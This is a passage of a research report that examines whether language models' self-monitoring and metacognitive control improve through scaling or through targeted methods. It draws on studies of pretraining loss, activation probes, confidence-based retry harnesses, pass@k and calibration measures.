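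OpenAI published this record for 13 models, tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

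The sharp bend may not reflect a lasting change of pace. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. The loss would then drop quickly only until OpenAI had used up the backlog. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

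### How much of the progress is scaling

If scaling means adding compute to the same recipe, much of this progress didn't come from scaling. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models became far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come after pretraining, including from the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

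Anthropic seems to have had a similar experience. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the Swedish news site Techkoll reports Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing the loss.

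Some of that gain came from scaling, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. But reasoning training was also a new method, and it rewarded long traces in which checking and backtracking could improve the answer. A good part of the progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been progress in metacognition, which developers got without aiming for it. That would support the first view and also mean that metacognition is very valuable.

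The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss fell much faster but METR, according to Techkoll, saw no matching break in two broad indexes of capability. In a short note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested as a possible reason that models may also differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly moves. Using extra tokens well seems a lot like control, since it requires rechecking, changing approach or stopping at the right time. But the note is a hypothesis that had less review than METR's usual research, and a model might also use tokens efficiently just by using fewer words per step.

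Researchers also disagree about why progress has sped up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for the assessment, although the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

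A late 2026 comment in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, each only once. Both jumps might mark the start of large-scale reasoning training, which reached Anthropic later. The forecaster Tom Davidson takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report* (2026), crediting some of the speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier, rather than to extra research effort.

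The dispute over what caused the recent acceleration matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for general progress. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total compute while it is a small part of the total, but not once it is a large part. If that growth was the main cause, general progress will probably slow, and targeted methods will have longer to be useful. If AI research labour was the main cause, general progress may keep accelerating, though AI researchers could also work on metacognition.

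### Compute and algorithms

Even within pretraining, compute is only one source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used grew by seven orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for nearly 40% of the combined growth.

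To find out where that 22,000-fold gain came from, the researchers removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching to a new architecture, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

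Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations produced larger efficiency gains at larger scales. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. The second was a rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain by 2023, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation.

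People also easily mistake better data for scaling. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of data and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and newer model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute. They warn that data quality might matter less for large models, and that better recipes may have helped mainly by making it possible to train with large amounts of compute.

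The first view is therefore much stronger as a claim about general progress than as a claim about compute. Recent gains came from combining more compute with better algorithms, data and reinforcement learning, rather than from adding compute to a fixed recipe. That combination could easily overtake a one-off improvement in metacognition. But developers keep much of their recipe secret, and it may already include work targeted at metacognition. If so, the recent gains, which seem to make such work unnecessary, are partly evidence for it.

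### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is probably the best case for the first view. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, was the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These results came soon after a large improvement in general pretraining, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

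The timing is suggestive, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss also measures only the base model, so it can't separate that model's contribution from those of its later training and the search and checking around it, such as teams of agents that try many approaches and check each other's proofs. Pachocki's general position implies that pretraining deserves most of the credit and that the rest is harness.

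Credit for a success is hard to divide between better pretraining and a large search. Suppose an older model finds a proof in one attempt out of a million, and a newer one in one out of a thousand. A single attempt will almost certainly fail with either model. With 1,000 attempts and a reliable checker, the older model has a 0.1% chance of success and the newer one has a 63% chance. Success is likely only with both the better pretraining and the large search, so either could be given nearly all of the credit.

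A proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a proof) replaces some of the model's own monitoring. The model still has to choose promising approaches and abandon bad ones, because the software can't detect that a half-finished idea will fail. Poor choices waste compute but don't produce a wrong theorem. A model that does very well in this setting could still fail to flag when its legal advice is doubtful.

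### When gains multiply

The search example points to the second view, on which targeted methods become more valuable as models grow. A simple formula separates the possibilities. Let *s* be the improvement from scaling alone, *m* the improvement from a metacognitive method alone, and *k* a number for how they interact:

total gain = *s* + *m* + *k* × *s* × *m*

If *k* is zero, the gains add up. A method with *m* = 2 points is then worth 2 points whether scaling has brought 10 points or 40. If *k* is 0.1, the method is worth 4 points when scaling has brought 10 and 10 points when it has brought 40, so scaling multiplies its value. If *k* is −0.02, its value falls from 1.6 points to 0.4 over the same range, and scaling is absorbing it, as the bitter lesson would predict.

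When *k* isn't zero, there is no right answer to what share of the gain comes from each route, because the last term depends on both. The comparison is ill-posed in that sense. But a developer with a fixed budget can still ask whether the next million dollars would do more good in compute or in metacognition, and that question has an answer whatever *k* is.

Scaling could plausibly raise or lower the value of error-catching. The points error-catching adds to a model's score equal the share of answers that are wrong at first, times the share of those errors the model notices, times the share of noticed errors it can fix. Here are three hypothetical models on the same test, assuming they never change a right answer to a wrong one.

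| | Wrong at first | Errors noticed | Noticed errors fixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 80% | 30% | 10% | 2.4 points |
| Middling model | 40% | 60% | 50% | 12 points |
| Strong model | 5% | 90% | 80% | 3.6 points |

Scaling would seem to multiply the value of error-catching if we tested only the weak and middling models, and to make it unnecessary if we tested only the middling and strong ones. The strong model gains little because the test is too easy for it, and it would have more errors to catch on harder problems. So a shrinking gain on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence that the skill has stopped mattering.

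Long tasks strengthen the case for complementarity. Suppose each step of a task has the same independent chance of error, and any error fails the task. A model with a 10% error rate per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps, and one with a 1% error rate has an even chance of completing about 69. If both learn to catch and repair half their errors, they reach about 14 and 138 steps. The horizon doubles in both cases, but the stronger model gains 69 steps and the weaker one gains 7. Measured in months of general progress, however, the benefit is the same for both if progress doubles the horizon at a steady rate. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether the gain "grows with scale" because they measure it differently.

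The best evidence for gains that grow with scale comes from pretraining. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses algorithms that do little at small compute scales, or even do harm, but become more useful as training compute rises. For example, a hypothetical design might be equivalent to having 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times the compute in a run 100,000 times larger. The transformer seems to have behaved this way. The pattern also fits Goemans and colleagues' point that extra inference did little until reinforcement learning made it useful.

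Most improvements don't seem to behave like this, though. Most of those Gundlach and colleagues tested were worth about the same factor at every scale they tried. Patel and Han found that data and model improvements mostly added up without interacting, and a simple additive model explained 88% of the variation in scores. If metacognitive methods resemble the typical improvement, each will be worth a fairly constant multiple of compute, and so will keep its value as models grow. That alone would contradict the strong form of the bitter lesson, but it would give no particular reason to expect the value to rise sharply.

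None of these studies tested metacognitive methods, so the sign of *k* for them is still unknown. That sign also affects how much to trust experiments on small models. If a method's value grows with scale, a disappointing result on a small open model could lead researchers to drop a method that would have worked well on a leading one. If larger models instead gain the same skills without the method, testing it on a small model will make it look far more useful than it would be on a leading one.

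## What models can do but do not do unprompted

Researchers have looked for unused ability in two ways. Some search inside a model for signals that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, then check whether its behavior depends on those signals. Others compare models before and after reinforcement learning to see whether training added new skills or made models use existing ones more often. Both approaches have found ability that models don't show by default, but using it is much harder than one would expect from the largest reported numbers.

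### Reading correctness from activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate the probability *p* that the answer the model has just written is right:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. With only three activations, *h* might be (2, −1, 0.5) and *w* might be (0.8, 0.4, −0.6). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9. If *b* is 0.1, the total is 1.0 and *p* is 73%.

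A real probe has thousands of weights. To train one, researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, then adjust *w* and *b* in small steps until *p* tends to be high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. The language model itself doesn't change. Researchers then test whether the probe still works on problems that weren't in its training data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the activations of six open reasoning models to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. They cut each reasoning trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained an intermediate answer, and had another model check those answers against the known solution. Each training example paired the activations at the end of a piece with the result of that check. Linear probes often did about as well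 as small neural networks.

The probes' discrimination was usually above 70% on the kind of problem they had trained on (chance is 50%). It was above 90% for the best model on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers.

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when an 8-billion-parameter model should stop working on competition problems. They stopped it at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 85% saved about 24%, the figure they highlight, with accuracy at 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe on the same budget. So the model often kept going after its activations indicated that it had finished. Using 19% fewer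 tokens lets the same budget cover about 23% more questions, but it does not raise accuracy.

The signal carried over unevenly between subjects. For the same model, discrimination was as follows.

| Probe trained on | School word problems | Competition maths | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 82% | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| Competition maths | 83% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
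| Logic puzzles | 77% | 74% | 81% | 67% |

The maths probes did little better than chance on logic puzzles, but even the probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 67% on them, so part of the drop comes from a weaker signal in logic. The logic probe ranked maths answers quite well but was badly calibrated, with an average error of 31 points on AIME. A rule like "stop at 90%" would therefore trigger at the wrong moments. These results give some support to the commenter on Herd's post who doubted that self-monitoring carries over between fields.

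A probe may also be detecting how hard a problem is. If a model gets easy problems right and hard ones wrong, a probe can predict correctness from any trace of difficulty in the activations, even if the model can't detect its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe had some success well before the model had written its answer. This fits the difficulty explanation, but it would also happen if the model could detect early on that an approach was working.

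The signal was much weaker in a similar model that hadn't learned to write long traces. General reasoning training therefore seems to have strengthened a form of monitoring that nobody was trying to train. People who expect scaling to supply these skills would predict this result.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

Models do use their confidence for some decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that strengthening or suppressing internal confidence signals changed how often models declined to answer. This is a simple form of control in Nelson and Narens's sense, since declining takes one decision rather than the several needed to rescue a failing solution.

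A model can also act consistently on a poor signal. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) presents evidence that a model's reported confidence is tied more closely to what it does next than to whether its answer is right. One possible reason is that training rewards a model for sounding cautious and declining at suitable times, without requiring the underlying signal to match whether its answers are right. If so, software that uses the signal to decide when to retry will often retry the wrong questions.

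Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can strengthen the link between a model's signals and its reports. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, used two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with how evenly it spread its probability over the answer options in a separate pass. In the other, the model chose between answering a question and handing it to someone else.

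After pretraining, the model's stated confidence already matched its actual uncertainty better than chance. General instruction training improved the match, and targeted fine-tuning improved it further. Training only on the choice to answer or delegate also improved the match, which suggests that both tasks use the same internal signal. Altering the relevant directions in the model's activations changed its confidence reports but left its accuracy largely the same.

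However, the study compared the model's reports with the model's own uncertainty, so a model that was confident in a wrong answer and reported that confidence would score well. The study is good evidence that training can connect an existing signal to the model's reports about itself, but it doesn't show that the model can find its mistakes.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports broader transfer than the probes showed. Models trained on English trivia questions became better at judging what they knew on other datasets and in other languages. The improvement extended to fictional facts they had just learned, so they weren't merely reacting to familiar-looking questions. A small share of the weights accounted for the gains. However, judging whether one knows a fact may be much easier than noticing an error in the second step of a long derivation.

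### The metacognitive harness

A scaffold can act on a model's confidence without any training. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, called a metacognitive harness.

1. Before doing any working, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it feels it knows the answer.
2. It solves the problem, then gives a second score for how sure it is of its answer, with a short reason.
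3. A small classifier, fitted beforehand on 100 separate problems, uses both scores to decide whether to trust the answer or try again.
4. For a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, scores and reasons, but not its earlier working, and gets an instruction to use a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a fresh call to the model reads them without the confidence scores and picks one.

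In the water problem from the start of this report, a model that had added a fixed quarter-litre each minute might give its answer a low score because no interval was skipped. On its next attempt, the model would see that doubt but not the faulty list of volumes. Leaving the list out seems to matter. When Cao and colleagues showed the model its full earlier working in a 100-question test, it scored 40%, compared with 44% from a single attempt.

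They ran the harness on 1,859 questions in expert-level science and maths, coding, and reasoning about images, and compared it with other ways of using more compute for an answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 |
| Criticise the answer, then revise it | 52.4% | $0.45 |
| Force longer reasoning by adding "Wait" | 51.5% | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, a separate model scores them | 49.8% | $1.32 |
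| Four attempts, the model reads them all and answers | 53.7% | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | $0.78 |

The harness added 8.6 points at 2.7 times the cost of a single attempt. On hard coding problems, it added almost 20 points. It also beat both methods that always made four attempts, at a little over half their cost. Criticising and revising gained more points per extra dollar than the harness, about 25 compared with 18, but fewer in total.

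It is less clear how much of this comes from monitoring. In the 100-question test, the harness scored 47.0%, while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%. Taken at face value, more than half of the three-point gain over a single attempt needed no monitoring. But with so few questions, the 95% interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%, so the test can't settle the matter. The result on all 1,859 questions is much firmer, but it has no comparison with random retries. On present evidence, the 8.6-point gain comes from both extra inference and better control, in unknown proportions.

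The gains did follow the pattern expected from good monitoring. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on questions where the model's confidence was low after its first attempt, and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where its confidence was high.

Cao and colleagues also examined the confidence scores of nine models. Most models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, but low confidence did not consistently lead to longer reasoning in any model. Only Sonnet 4.6 passed every test of discrimination and calibration, and Cao and colleagues conclude that confidence good enough to build a harness on is rare. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because their classifier corrected the poor calibration of most of the other models, though they didn't run the harness on those models.

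### Cognitive tools

The harness controls when the model tries again. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) instead let the model choose when to use four "tools" as it worked. The tools were for breaking down the question, recalling similar solved problems, checking the current answer for flaws, and backtracking. Each tool is another call to the same model with its own prompt, and the result goes back into the main line of reasoning.

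With these tools, GPT-4.1's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about five problems. The NeurIPS abstract of *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* gives higher figures, 32% and 53%, which shows how much scores on such a small test can vary between versions of an experiment.

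The results for the open models are more informative because the researchers averaged many runs on three sets of maths problems. The larger model in each family gained more. The smaller Qwen model gained 2 points and the larger one 11, while the smaller Llama model gained 6 and the larger one 17. The value of metacognitive methods may therefore grow with scale, but four models are too few to establish this.

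Cognitive tools need no training, so any ability they bring out is unused ability in the strict sense. But the comparison favored the tools. The baseline prompt only told the model to solve the problem, while the tool version had a long prompt, extra calls to the model and permission to write code, and the inference budget was not held fixed. A fairer baseline would probably shrink the gain, although on one small test a single long prompt listing similar steps raised the largest Llama model's score only from 53% to 66%, compared with 80% with the tools.

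### What pass@*k* measures

If a few prompts can nearly match a model trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps that training mostly teaches models to use skills they already have. Researchers usually test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. (This *k* has nothing to do with the interaction number in the earlier formula for gains from scaling and metacognition.) To estimate it, they draw *n* attempts, count the *c* right ones, and work out how often a random choice of *k* attempts would include at least one of those:

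pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are right. Then pass@1 is 20%. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain no right answer, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of the three is right, is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. By the same method, pass@5 is 78%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@*k* at larger values of *k*. For example, a base model might solve each of four problems in 10% of its attempts. After training, it might solve three of them in 60% of attempts and never solve the fourth, which raises its pass@1 from 10% to 45%. But with 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model has the higher pass@*k*, because it can solve all four problems given enough attempts, while the trained model can't exceed 75%.

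### The case that training selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The models they compared had learned from automatic checks of their final answers. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-style problems and tested it on others from the same collection.

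| | Right on one attempt | At least one right in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Given many attempts at the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. The base model was also quite likely to write the trained model's solutions to two of the problems.

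Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues checked the models' reasoning. They examined 25 very hard school problems that the base model had answered correctly at least once, and found sound reasoning for 24. They concluded that this kind of training makes models find good solutions more often but does not give them new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, did increase the range of problems that a model could solve.

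Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea more directly by trying to rebuild a trained model from its base model. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a vector (a fixed list of numbers) that makes the base model more likely to produce that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model then generated text while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

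For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models while nudging only about 5 to 12% of tokens. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school word problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model. Adding randomly chosen vectors from the set closed only 20 to 28% of the gap in the two models tested, so the choice of step matters. For distilled models, the hybrid closed just 11% of the gap, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds something new.

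The hybrid did worse than its average on the two harder sets of maths problems, where it closed only 49 to 60% of the gap for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The remaining gap might reflect new skill, or the method may be too crude to close it. The experiments also covered only mathematics.

The ability to check answers seems to exist before task-specific training. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model trained on the number puzzle Countdown checks its own answers. Disabling as few as three attention heads, small parts of the network that move information between tokens, could stop the checking. The base model, which had not had this training, contained similar components.

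These results support Herd's premise that models have the right behaviours but don't use them at the right times. But choosing when to check or backtrack is itself the metacognitive skill, and in Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid it came from the trained model. The base model had the reasoning steps but lacked the control to deploy them. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplied that control, which is a point in favour of relying on general training to develop the skill.

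### When the behaviours are missing

Some base models rarely check their results or backtrack. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two small models identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B already did both fairly often, while Llama-3.2-3B rarely did either. After training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

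The researchers then trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that included checking and backtracking, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well if they showed these behaviours. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from longer answers alone. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these behaviours, a tiny amount for pretraining.

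This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit that almost never appears. It also shows that a missing skill can be easy to add, at least in a 3-billion-parameter model on one puzzle. For a developer, whether a skill is unused or missing then matters less than how easy the problem is to fix. The distinction is more important to someone trying to work out what a released model can already do.

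### The case that training creates

Several later results count against the view that reinforcement learning only selects reasoning the base model can already produce. One is that the base model doesn't always catch up with the trained model when both get more attempts. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on AIME, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts tested. According to the paper, pass@*k* is also sensitive to the settings used to generate answers, such as how much randomness they allow.

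The length and design of training may matter too. Yue and colleagues trained for only 450 steps and left open whether much more training would change the result. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what models can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of problems.

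The clearest gains come from combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to one fed into the next, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of the chains, against 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 58.5% to 78.4%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. The paper adds that pass@*k* alone wouldn't have revealed this.

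*OMEGA* (2025), however, reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved individual maths skills but improved performance much less reliably on problems that combine them, and that accuracy was near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It reports that reinforcement learning can build new combinations when a model has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what is there. As of early 2026, it was still unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way, according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026).

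The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. In the earlier example of a three-step recovery, a base model that takes each step 20% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so the skill would count as already present under pass@256. If the task needed ten such steps, the base model would complete it about once in ten million attempts, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the model completes the task 11% of the time. Training has created an ability to complete the task only by selecting steps the model could already take. A simple prompt probably couldn't have brought out that ability, so it wasn't part of an overhang.

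### Someone has to pick the right answer

In the olympiad experiment, the base model was right on 10% of single attempts, and it solved 69% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. The 59-point difference isn't necessarily unused ability. Yue and colleagues used pass@*k* to find the limits of what a model can produce, and they say that it doesn't measure practical usefulness.

Some of the difference may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues' checks of the solution steps suggest that luck wasn't the main explanation, but reading all 256 solutions to every problem is impractical.

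A bigger obstacle is that a user with 256 different solutions doesn't know which one to believe. As in the water problem, the most common answer may be wrong. Monitoring the answers with a checker helps only if the checker is very accurate, and it has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then half of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only 1% of attempts are right, about 92% of the accepted answers are wrong.

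In Cao and colleagues' results, most of the gain from making several attempts was lost when choosing among them. With four attempts per question, Sonnet 4.6 produced at least one right answer on 60.5% of questions, 12 points more than with a single attempt. Using a separate model trained to score answers recovered only 1.5 of those points, and letting Sonnet read all four attempts recovered about 5. Choosing by the model's stated confidence didn't help. In the 100-question test, taking the attempt with the highest confidence scored 44%, the same as making one attempt, while a perfect choice would have scored 53%. Confidence varied a lot between questions but very little between attempts at the same question.

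In programming with good tests, or mathematics with a proof assistant, software can pick out a correct attempt, so pass@*k* comes close to the success rate a user can get by running *k* attempts. Even then, the gain takes a lot of inference compute and so belongs mostly to scaling. Legal advice and research plans have no such checker. For these tasks, the difference between pass@1 and pass@*k* is the most that perfect monitoring could add by choosing among *k* attempts, and current models' monitoring recovers only part of it.

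## Whether newer and larger models monitor themselves better

If self-monitoring improves as models grow, developers can get much of it by waiting for larger models, and work aimed specifically at self-monitoring matters less. Studies comparing models of different sizes and ages have found conflicting results, partly because several common measures of self-monitoring rise whenever a model gets better at the task itself.

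### Better calibration without better monitoring

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 60 of 100 questions right. It is overconfident by 30 points. If its successor also states 90% every time but gets 85 right, the gap falls to 5 points. The successor is far better calibrated, but neither model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

Calibration can even improve while a model's reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examines a model before and after it learned to imitate another model's medical reasoning. Its accuracy and two standard calibration scores improved, but more of its reasoning steps were factually wrong. Both before and after, a step that the model hedged was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than one it stated flatly, so its hedging still distinguished less reliable steps from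 more reliable ones. But it hardly hedged more often than before, even though more of its steps were wrong.

A model that always reports the same confidence gets no credit for discrimination, but a model can score higher on discrimination because it is better at the task. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out a weakness of this kind in the usual measures and recommend meta-*d*′, which psychologists divide by *d*′ to get the M-ratio.

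### The M-ratio

Take a test of true-or-false statements. Suppose that each statement gives the model an internal reading, positive if the statement seems true and negative if it seems false, plus random noise that follows a bell curve. Task skill, *d*′, is the distance between the average reading for true statements and the average for false ones, in standard deviations of the noise. For a model that doesn't lean towards either answer,

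*d*′ = 2 × *z*(accuracy)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 84% gives *z* ≈ 1, so *d*′ is about 2. An accuracy of 69% gives a *d*′ of about 1.

An ideal monitor would base its confidence on how far the reading is from zero, because noise can easily flip a reading close to zero. Its discrimination would then depend only on its skill. It would be about 66% at a *d*′ of 1, 73% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. Meta-*d*′ works backwards from the discrimination a model actually shows to the skill at which an ideal monitor would show the same. (In practice, researchers fit it to the whole pattern of confidence ratings.) The M-ratio is then

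M = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

A ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the information behind its answers. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a lower ratio indicates under-monitoring, and a higher one means that confidence carries more information than expected.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
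| Task skill (*d*′) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Discrimination | 66% | 73% |
| Discrimination of an ideal monitor with that skill | 66% | 80% |
| Meta-*d*′ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| M-ratio | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The large model's confidence is a better guide to its errors, which makes it more useful to a developer deciding which answers to retry. But its metacognition has improved less than the abilities it monitors. If monitoring had kept pace with skill, discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would have risen to 80%.

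The M-ratio needs a constrained format such as true-or-false and is undefined for open-ended questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli instead measured how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its answer is right. Across four models and 224,000 trials, the amount varied nearly twofold, and accuracy didn't predict it. Earlier versions of the paper reported that more accurate models monitored themselves less well, but Cacioli traced much of that pattern to a scoring method biased by answer length.

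Measures of self-monitoring also depend on how researchers obtain a model's confidence. Liu and colleagues report M-ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 in studies that used the probabilities of the model's tokens, but 0.62 to 0.92 in studies where models stated their confidence. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, over 75% of the ratings fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better results. If the rating scale changed between tests of two generations of models, the effect could therefore look like an improvement in the models.

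### Ackerman's delegation games

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts methods from animal research so that it doesn't rely on models' stated confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. If the model can detect its own uncertainty, it should pass its teammate the questions it would get wrong, which Ackerman identified from a separate test.

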